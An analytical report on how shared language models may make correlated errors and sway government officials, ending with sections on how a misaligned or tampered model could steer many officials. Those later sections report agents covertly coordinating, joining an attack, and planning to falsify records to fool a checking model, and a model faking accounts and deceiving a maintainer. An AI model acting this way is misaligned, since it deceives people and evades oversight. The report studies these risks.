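On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, models that shared an architecture (the basic design of the network) agreed on wrong answers about 8 points more often, and models of similar size also tended to make the same mistakes. So a government that buys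 the best model from each of several companies may be choosing models whose remaining errors overlap most.

Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A 60% match is less remarkable if one wrong answer is much more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that raw agreement depends partly on how strongly each wrong option attracts models in general. If the options for a question about the virus include an outdated estimate that many textbooks repeat, people who don't know the answer might choose it too. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for judging whether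 models are unusually alike. But an outdated figure in three briefings is just as harmful to the minister, whatever led the models to choose it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. An official might not know which model was best, so voting could still beat picking one at random, but it could not recover the correct answers that only a few models gave.

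Confidence scores may not help identify errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models had high confidence scores on wrong answers they shared. However, there were only 12 such answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

A department that swaps a strong model for a weak one to get a different opinion could make its advice worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated a job market using its third dataset, 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. With random rankings, fewer than 1% would have got none, although some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. But in a second simulation, firms hired the best applicants when each used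 a recent, accurate model, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

### Spiro's forecasting studies

Multiple-choice tests mostly cover known facts, but ministers often need forecasts. In the first of three studies, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. He defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

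The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs correlated at about 0.75, for an average of 0.77. Because the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, Spiro also recalculated the average without 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and it barely changed, to 0.78. He concludes that the three models are effectively "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3, though the formula gives 1.2.

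The main weakness is the definition of error. Both models are scored against the same outcome, which alone makes their errors correlate. If an event has a true probability of 50%, two sensible forecasters will both say roughly 50%. Both will be about 0.5 too low if the event happens and about 0.5 too high if it doesn't, so their errors correlate even though neither forecaster made a mistake.

A calculation that is not in Spiro's paper shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and each forecaster misjudges that probability by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's misjudgment has a variance of 0.04, so each forecaster's total error has a variance of 0.29. Because the forecasters share the outcome, their errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86, even though their misjudgments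 are unrelated. If every event had a 10% chance instead, the correlation would be about 0.69.

Spiro's 0.77 lies between those two figures, so it cannot be read as a measure of shared bias. The effective number of 1.2 is also misleading, because much of the error comes from unpredictable events, and no number of independent advisers could remove it. The 0.77 also cannot be compared directly with the 0.1 to 0.3 for people, because Spiro took that range from a 2014 paper and did not calculate it from individual forecasters' errors on the same questions. Human forecasters scored by his method would probably have highly correlated errors too.

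The résumé ratings have a milder version of this problem. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the errors correlated at around 0.65, but the researchers measured errors against one set of human ratings. If a human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model that rated it fairly would appear to have made the same mistake.

Spiro's averages are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. If officials asked these models whether the disease would spread, all three might lean towards saying yes.

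The second study tested whether such errors had passed to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both people and models tended towards the true outcome, and once Spiro controlled for this, the models' influence was no longer statistically significant.

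The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that he would have needed about 500 questions to raise that to 80%. The second forecast often came a couple of months after ChatGPT's launch, when many forecasters may not have been using it. The model answers also came from 2025, so the forecasters could not have consulted those models in early 2023.

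In the third study, Spiro divided questions into five topics and compared where people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT, the patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both groups overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. He suggests that models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a model would tend to confirm an official's existing misconceptions. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what he would expect if people were copying models.

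I put little weight on either number. The change was not statistically significant, and the later period had just 60 questions across all five topics. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions, and people and models were scored on the same outcomes, so a few surprising "no" results would have made both look too optimistic.

### Tests on 2026 models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a better test of current models. Models acted as judges by choosing the better of two answers to a prompt, and a choice counted as an error if it differed from a reference label. If the labels were right, two judges with unrelated mistakes would have an error correlation near zero.

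GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies. When they judged 400 pairs of answers, they were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, they count as 1.4 independent judges.

On another set of 300 pairs, the judges' average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge. That difference could easily be chance, but voting clearly did not improve accuracy much.

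As on the leaderboards, using models from different companies did little to make errors less alike. Across six frontier models, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five of these small models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven models was less accurate (91.5%) than a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%).

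Wrong labels could account for some of the apparent overlap. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 5% of the pairs, each judge would be marked right about 92% of the time. Their errors would correlate at about 0.33, because every judge that was right about a mislabelled pair would be marked wrong. This calculation is not in the paper either. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change in the correlation, but they report this for their small open models. Frontier models make far fewer mistakes, so wrong labels could account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Even so, having 3% of the labels wrong would not be enough to explain a correlation of 0.56.

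Advising a minister is very different from choosing between two answers, because a briefing can fail by leaving out an option or giving a good argument too little weight, and no answer key covers those failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* leaves open-ended writing to future research but cites a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Similar responses could still all be correct. A more useful test would be to ask several current models for advice on the same policy problems and have specialists look for shared mistakes and omissions. I know of no published study that has done this.

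### Where models give different advice

The comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on the AI export rule came from a larger study, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six commercial models the same 31-item checklist and asked them to score how strongly a policy addressed each item, such as testing requirements or export controls. They then combined the item scores into a score from 0 to 100 for each of five broad goals.

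They published detailed results for five documents, including the EU's Digital Markets Act and Colorado's AI law. All six models gave the highest score to the same goal on every document. Their secondary scores were much less consistent, as in these results for the AI section of the 2026 US defence authorisation act:

| Model | National security | Safety and security | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
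| GPT-5.2 | 55.8 | 46.0 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 43.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 59.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 38.8 | 33.8 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 |

An official who used Grok to summarise this section might tell a minister that it was almost entirely about national security. A Gemini summary would probably give much more space to safety and industry. Carvão and colleagues report that, across the wider study, Grok put more than 70% of its total score on one goal in nearly two-thirds of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy.

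These tendencies may not be stable. The paper describes Gemini as one of the models that concentrate most on the main goal, but on the defence act Gemini scored both secondary goals higher than any of the other five models did. The paper also used only one prompt, and it acknowledges that vendors' updates could narrow or widen the differences. The scores measure emphasis, so a difference between two models does not prove that either one is wrong.

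Foreign policy tests show a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collaborated on the project with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. Specialists wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has rejected a border treaty and must either accept its neighbour's position or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers produced 66,473 questions by swapping different countries into the scenarios.

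The models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the smallest of Meta's Llama models recommended force more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The small Llama model chose force much more often than a larger model in the same family, so two models from one company can differ more in their advice than two from rival companies.

On the other subjects, the models gave fairly similar answers. All seven recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time to each of the five main countries in the test. They also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. When the only choices were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern was largely the same when Jensen and colleagues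 used only scenarios that applied to all five countries.

A national security adviser who asked two of these models about a border dispute might get different answers on whether to send troops. Yet both models could recommend force more readily than they would to a Chinese official in the same position, and comparing their answers would not reveal that shared bias. However, the tests have no correct answers and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current model would give bad advice in a real crisis.

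### Why models share facts but differ in emphasis

The most obvious reason different models make the same errors is that developers train them on much of the same public text. An outdated figure that appears on thousands of web pages can end up in every model.

Missing information can have the same effect. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold study this mathematically for simple yes-or-no classifiers in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Suppose a rare strain of the virus survives unusually long in meat and accounts for one in every 1,000 recorded cases. A random sample of 1,000 cases will miss it about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample will then lack the same information. Retraining on the same data can fix errors caused only by random choices during training, but it won't help much here. The developers would need about 4,600 cases to bring the chance of missing the strain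 below 1%. Language models are far more complicated than these classifiers, but they could plausibly share blind spots in the same way.

Similar training methods might also make models alike. Spiro suggests that training on people's ratings of answers could give different companies' models the same habits, but he did not test this. Hossain and colleagues tried one related method on three small open models, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence against that method as a general explanation, but frontier models are trained for much longer, which could have a different effect.

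A developer can also train a model on answers that another model wrote, which is often cheaper than paying people to write them. Training text collected from the web may include other models' writing as well. Both practices could copy mistakes from one company's product to another's, but none of these studies measures how often that happens.

Shared training data is less likely to determine what a model emphasises in a briefing. A model can learn from its training text that the defence act contains safety provisions, but the text does not determine how much space they deserve in a summary. That depends more on later training and system prompts, which differ between companies. Carvão and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because broad principles leave room for people and algorithms to rate particular answers differently. Shared data may still affect judgements like these,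 since it may have caused the shared tilt in the CSIS tests, which also concerns judgement.

If the three departments used different vendors' models for their papers on the import ban, the papers might differ in emphasis but still contain the same wrong survival figure. They would look more independent than three briefings from one model, so the minister might be less likely to ask where the figure came from.

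## How far a model's advice changes its users' conclusions

If a model gives officials a wrong figure for how long the foot-and-mouth virus survives in meat, the error does little harm unless they believe it. A model can change an official's conclusion in four ways. The official may accept its recommendation, rely on the facts a summary happened to include, keep its wording in a draft, or get used to asking the model before thinking about a question. Researchers have tested some of these effects much better than others, and mostly on members of the public.

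### Accepting a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

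People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The rates fit that conclusion, but changing an answer is not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

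Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

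The paper probably overstates how often both groups rejected correct AI advice. It reports a rate of about 45%, which would suggest that distrust of AI is a bigger problem than deference. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in eight of every 18 cases, there should have been about 520 trials in total. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept that answer would then have been counted as rejecting good advice.

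An experiment much closer to office work provides better evidence that people ignore good advice. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers varied the suggestions' accuracy from 53% to 100%.

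Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%. But on the questions that caseworkers without a chatbot found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers must have accepted the chatbot's wrong answer to questions they would have got right alone. On the hardest questions, caseworkers followed the chatbot too little. Those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, when copying its answers would have given them 100%.

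The caseworkers resisted the chatbot, but often when it was right, so a department can't count on its staff to be sceptical specifically when the model is wrong.

### Facts chosen by the model

An official has less reason to be on guard when a summary contains no recommendation. The closest evidence comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studied people writing with an assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Similarly, an official could check every sentence of a summary about the import ban and never learn that the original report discussed a cheaper alternative. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. A direct test would give officials summaries of the same documents with different omissions and compare their decisions.

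In a much larger project, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute tested how far selected facts can change people's views (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to, and had instructed the AI models to persuade by giving information.

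The AI models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance, and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

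The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. This is a problem for any tool that produces long answers full of factual claims in seconds. But the AI in these experiments was arguing for one side, which a government briefing tool normally isn't supposed to do. The results are therefore better evidence of what someone could achieve by secretly steering such a tool than of the effect of an ordinary error.

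When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring for a policy that takes a year to develop, because officials have time to reconsider, but not for an import ban that the minister has to decide on the same evening.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a biased model shifted their decisions about public resources in the direction of its bias, regardless of their own politics. Most of them did not notice.

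### Wording adopted while drafting

Officials often use AI to help them write, and this can change what they think. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards showed that it had also shifted their own opinions.

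A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the AI's view on a scale from 1 to 5, even if they didn't accept its text. That is an eighth of the scale, about the same proportion as the 13-point shift in the persuasion experiments, although the topics and questions differed. The writing experiments measured opinions soon after the task, so they don't show how long the change lasted.

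Warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that the biased suggestions had a stronger effect than reading the same kind of arguments. The researchers attribute this to users effectively writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe.

Civil servants may be less swayed by a model's advice than most people, because they regularly write arguments for positions they don't hold. But the minister reads the draft, so a slanted one can do harm even if the civil servant's opinion hasn't changed. Government tools also tend to write whole paragraphs, and earlier research cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) found that paragraph-length suggestions influenced people's opinions more than shorter ones.

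### Asking before thinking

In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to give an answer before seeing any advice, but an official who asks the model first has no answer of their own to compare with the model's.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgement. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI system that made mistakes. The wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it first. This may also help explain why wrong advice misled the caseworkers so badly, since they saw each suggestion alongside the question, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

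Letting officials make the final decision does not remove the problem and may increase their reliance on AI. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants followed an algorithm's recommendations more closely than a person's, although the recommendations were almost always identical. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm over the person if they could adjust its recommendation afterwards.

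Repeated use could increase a model's influence on its users' conclusions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. An official who uses a model every day for a year has far more exposure than a participant in a single online session.

AI advice can also reduce people's biases. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios based on well-known errors, such as continuing with a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Some participants saw AI advice automatically, some had to click to see it, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice could reduce the errors, but its effect depended on the type of error and the design of the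 tool. Asking officials to record a provisional view before they open the model would take little effort, and the Spanish results suggest it would help more than a general warning. Telling people about a system's specific errors can also make them check more carefully, but reminding them that they are responsible for the decision may not.

### How far the results apply to officials

Few experiments have tested serving officials. In the largest, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistan's courts, and training in how to use it. Another received AI and general training in technology and law, and the third received only the general training.

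JudgeGPT combined GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani judicial opinions and statutes. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that, with appropriate training, the tool increased the number of cases resolved by 6.3% with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. This is good evidence that AI can help an overloaded court, but the results don't measure how much judges deferred to the tool. If it misread one statute in the same way for hundreds of judges, the average quality of their judgments might hardly change.

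The West Point cadets were future officers, and the Los Angeles caseworkers worked for charities rather than the government. Comparable experiments on legislators, or on officials who brief ministers, are hard to find. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) registers a trial of whether an AI tool improves how government officials in Sri Lanka use evidence. The trial is due to run until 2028.

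Paid online participants may be easier to influence than officials. They often have no stake in the answer and know little about the subject, whereas an agriculture official may have worked on animal disease for 20 years. In the aircraft experiment, people who did better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers. Officials also have colleagues who can object, although a colleague who checks with the same model may get the same wrong answer.

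Other differences could make officials more deferential. Participants in the aircraft experiment changed their answers more often on harder pictures, and officials face difficult questions under time pressure. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and officials might treat their department's approval of a tool as the same kind of assurance. Officials may also check a very good model less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

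Ministers sometimes use models themselves. The Institute for Government worries that they could become too attached to superficial talking points from a model, which would make it harder for officials to give them good advice. No experiment has measured this effect, but the model's influence would come after most of the normal checks on a submission.

### Whether users become more alike

Most of these studies report averages, which do not show whether the people using a model reached more similar conclusions. A few studies of writing have looked at variety directly. *When Stereotypes GTG* describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He, who found that essays were more alike with some AI assistants than with others, depending on how varied the assistants' suggestions were. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found a similar loss of variety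 in style. But two briefings can sound alike and still reach different conclusions. Spiro's study of human forecasters detected no transfer of the models' errors.

Less variety in decisions can be an improvement. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* gives the example of a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami, who was almost 17 times more likely to be allowed to stay under the most lenient judge in the building than under the strictest. Shared advice could make such decisions fairer. In the paper's simulations, however, highly biased advice from an algorithm did more harm than equally biased advice from people, because the algorithm's advice did not vary as human advice does.

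A simple calculation, not from any of these studies, shows how much deference to the model is too much. Suppose three departments each estimate how long the virus survives in meat. Their estimates and the model's are each typically off by 10 days, and all these errors are unrelated. Each department then mixes the model's estimate with its own, and the minister averages the three results.

| Weight given to the model | Typical error of one department | Typical error of the minister's average |
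|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 days | 5.8 days |
| 25% | 7.9 days | 5.0 days |
| 50% | 7.1 days | 5.8 days |
| 75% | 7.9 days | 7.6 days |
| 100% | 10.0 days | 10.0 days |

A little reliance on the model helps everyone. At 75% reliance, each department is still more accurate than it would be alone, but the minister is worse off than if nobody had used the model. A department that tested only its own accuracy would find no reason to stop using it.

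The result is different for a model that is typically off by only five days. If all three departments copied it, the minister's average would also be off by five days, which is better than not using the model. But the average would be off by only 3.8 days if each department gave the model slightly more than half the weight and its own judgement the rest.

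## What a misaligned or tampered model could do through many officials

The last calculation assumed that the model guesses too high on some questions and too low on others. A misaligned model would err in whichever direction served its own aims, and a tampered one would err in the direction its tamperer wanted. Suppose the model that the agriculture, trade and finance departments share leans slightly towards any proposal that gives AI systems more access to government records. Each briefing could look reasonable, but the lean might still change what the government does. That argument has four premises:

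1. Copies of one model share dispositions.
2. The copies don't need to communicate to push the same way.
3. Small pushes add up across people and decisions.
4. Officials treat agreement among colleagues as confirmation.

### Whether copies would push the same way

Officials using the same version of a model share the same weights, so a bias in the weights can affect all of them. But the answers also depend on the system prompt, the files and the wording of the question. In AlgorithmWatch's test with the two politicians' emails, the model's advice reversed from one email to the other, and such reversals would tend to cancel out across departments. A bias adds up only if it persists despite these differences. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 therefore distinguishes consistent goals from "context-dependent misalignment", which appears only in particular circumstances.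 Someone tampering with a model has an easier task, because they can choose a trigger that many officials' questions share.

The best evidence that copies can act alike without communicating comes from an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that discovered it could leave messages for others in folder names on a shared server. That agent did not know that others had started a separate message board about five hours earlier. Newcomers often understood very terse messages at once, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar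 work. OpenAI has said its agents had used such boards in training since May, so they may have learned to do this there.

But only about 1,200 agents used the main board, and those that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. So every copy of a model can share a disposition that appears in the behavior of only a few. The attack on Hugging Face also depended on the agents sharing what they found, so it supports the second premise only as it applies to the simpler step of starting a board.

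### How small pushes add up

Suppose nine officials vote on a bad proposal that needs a majority to pass, and each has an independent 40% chance of backing it. The proposal will pass about 27% of the time. If a shared model raises each official's chance to 45%, it will pass about 38% of the time. Raising only one official's chance to 45% would add about one percentage point to the original 27%.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. The effect is large because the vote is close. If each official had only a 10% chance of backing the proposal, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing even after the same five-point push. Many decisions also fall to a single minister, who can reject advice that all nine officials support.

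Outsiders would struggle to detect the model's push. If the push were the same on every question, the officials' remaining mistakes would still be unrelated, so the formula for the equivalent number of independent advisers would still give nine. An auditor who knew that 27% of bad proposals normally pass would need to follow about 130 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 38%. In practice, nobody knows the normal pass rate, and people disagree about which proposals are bad.

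A five-point shift is a plausible assumption because the one-sided AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments shifted opinions by more than that, although people can change their opinion without changing their vote. Persuasion can also backfire. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) point out in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that a specious argument may make its reader more attentive and less trusting.

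The calculation leaves out officials' influence on one another. An official who hears that two colleagues support the proposal may drop their own doubts, as happened between agencies over Iraq's mobile laboratories. The proposal would then pass more than 38% of the time. Officials who know that their colleagues asked the same model might instead discount the agreement. Most experiments on AI advice test people one at a time, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

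### The chance that somebody notices

Suppose instead that biased advice appears at random in one of every 10,000 conversations, and officials notice it 1% of the time. If each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to OneGov's AI products had one conversation, about 350 answers would be biased. The chance that nobody noticed any of them would be 0.99^350, or about 3%. These rates are also invented, but they show why officials would probably detect a model that misbehaved at random across a whole government.

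Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the company argues that a model trying to do harm would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company monitors its models, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. But this part of the argument covers use inside Anthropic. For government use, the February report rates monitoring as only a weak safeguard, because the company sees much less of what its models do for customers.

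The 3% figure also depends on the bad advice containing something officials could notice. But a briefing can recommend the wrong option using accurate facts and a defensible judgement about which of them matter most. If officials noticed such advice only 0.01% of the time, the chance that all 350 cases went unnoticed would be about 97%.

Officials who notice a biased answer may take it for an ordinary mistake. If the model also made ordinary errors in one conversation in 100, and officials spotted 1% of them, they would find about 350 ordinary errors alongside three or four biased answers. Nobody could tell which were which unless somebody collected the reports and checked whom the mistakes favoured.

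A model could also tailor its advice to the reader. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours to test for, includes "leadership manipulation", in which a model adapts its persuasion to a decision-maker's role and gives different people different information. The finance department might read that wider access to records saves money, while the trade department reads that it speeds up customs checks. Officials who compared briefings would find separate arguments for the same conclusion, which would look more like independent confirmation than identical ones. The paper does not report that any model has done this to a government.

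Together, the two illustrations show a more serious gap. Pushing the nine voters takes only nine conversations if each official consults the model once. At a 1% chance of notice per conversation, there is a 91% chance that nobody notices. Having many conversations protects a government from a model that misbehaves everywhere, but does little against one that misbehaves only on a few important decisions. Such a model would need to recognise those decisions and behave normally the rest of the time, which is much harder than having a general lean.

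### What models have done so far

Models have recently shown several of the abilities this would take. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Levy and colleagues recount that the model tried to get malicious code into a publicly developed software project. It created a fake account to submit the code and a second one to endorse it, then emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval. When a user of the project asked questions, the model gave false reassurances. Nobody had told it to deceive people. The attack failed because people were vigilant.

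The second fake account is directly relevant to the fourth premise, because the model used it to fake agreement and make its proposal look sound. However, the conditions were unusual, because the institute had removed the model's normal safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. The institute later built a test with simulated internet access, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive.

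The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated well. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". If AI agents in government had the same inclination, an agent reviewing briefings might be lenient towards the agent that wrote them. At least one agent in the attack concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, according to an extract in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

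These agents also read the research paper behind the test, decided that a second model would check how they had obtained their answers, and worked on ways to falsify their records. OpenAI had not set up that check. The behaviour is related to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This makes good test results less reassuring, because the model may behave differently when it expects nobody to look. Anthropic believes that its own tests remain reliable despite this problem. But it also says the Hugging Face attack made it less confident in its argument that severe misalignment is unlikely to arise by accident and would be easy to spot.

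The evidence about aims is much weaker than the evidence about abilities. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and in the cases METR examined, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Mythos 5 was also trying to pass a test. In a June progress report, before either incident, METR (2026) found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. None of METR, Anthropic, or Levy and colleagues describes a model steering officials towards its own ends.

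Investigators could easily have missed such a case, because they have mostly studied other kinds of incidents. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI investigating one attack, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though it says such agents are often unreliable. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents under investigation would have done anything worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

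METR's June report also found that the most advanced models wrote out their reasoning when working on hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning would probably catch many harmful plans. But slanting a paragraph is much easier than breaking into a server, and a model might do it without writing out any reasoning that would reveal the plan.

### How a developer rates the risk to governments

Anthropic treats AI advice to governments as a separate risk. Its February report describes "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model uses its influence over what decision-makers read to further its own interests. The company thinks governments account for a large majority of the remaining risk outside AI developers. Anthropic (2025) had already listed this pathway in a pilot report, and the August 2026 report kept it.

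Anthropic's main reassurance is that Opus 4.6 has no consistent goal that would lead it to sabotage decisions. Occasional misbehaviour would not be enough to influence a government, which would take many subtle actions across many conversations. This argument is reasonable, but for government settings it relies on what the report calls "a few very lightweight assessments". Anthropic also finds it hard to rule out a hidden behaviour planted by an adversary, because it sees too little of how governments use its models to test them realistically. It thinks such an attack is unlikely to succeed and has seen no successful example.

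The Pentagon's quick uptake of GenAI.mil shows that governments are not always slow to adopt AI. This weakens another of Anthropic's reassurances, that governments would adopt AI cautiously and so limit a model's influence on officials, although GenAI.mil didn't offer Claude. By August, Anthropic had raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the security blogger.

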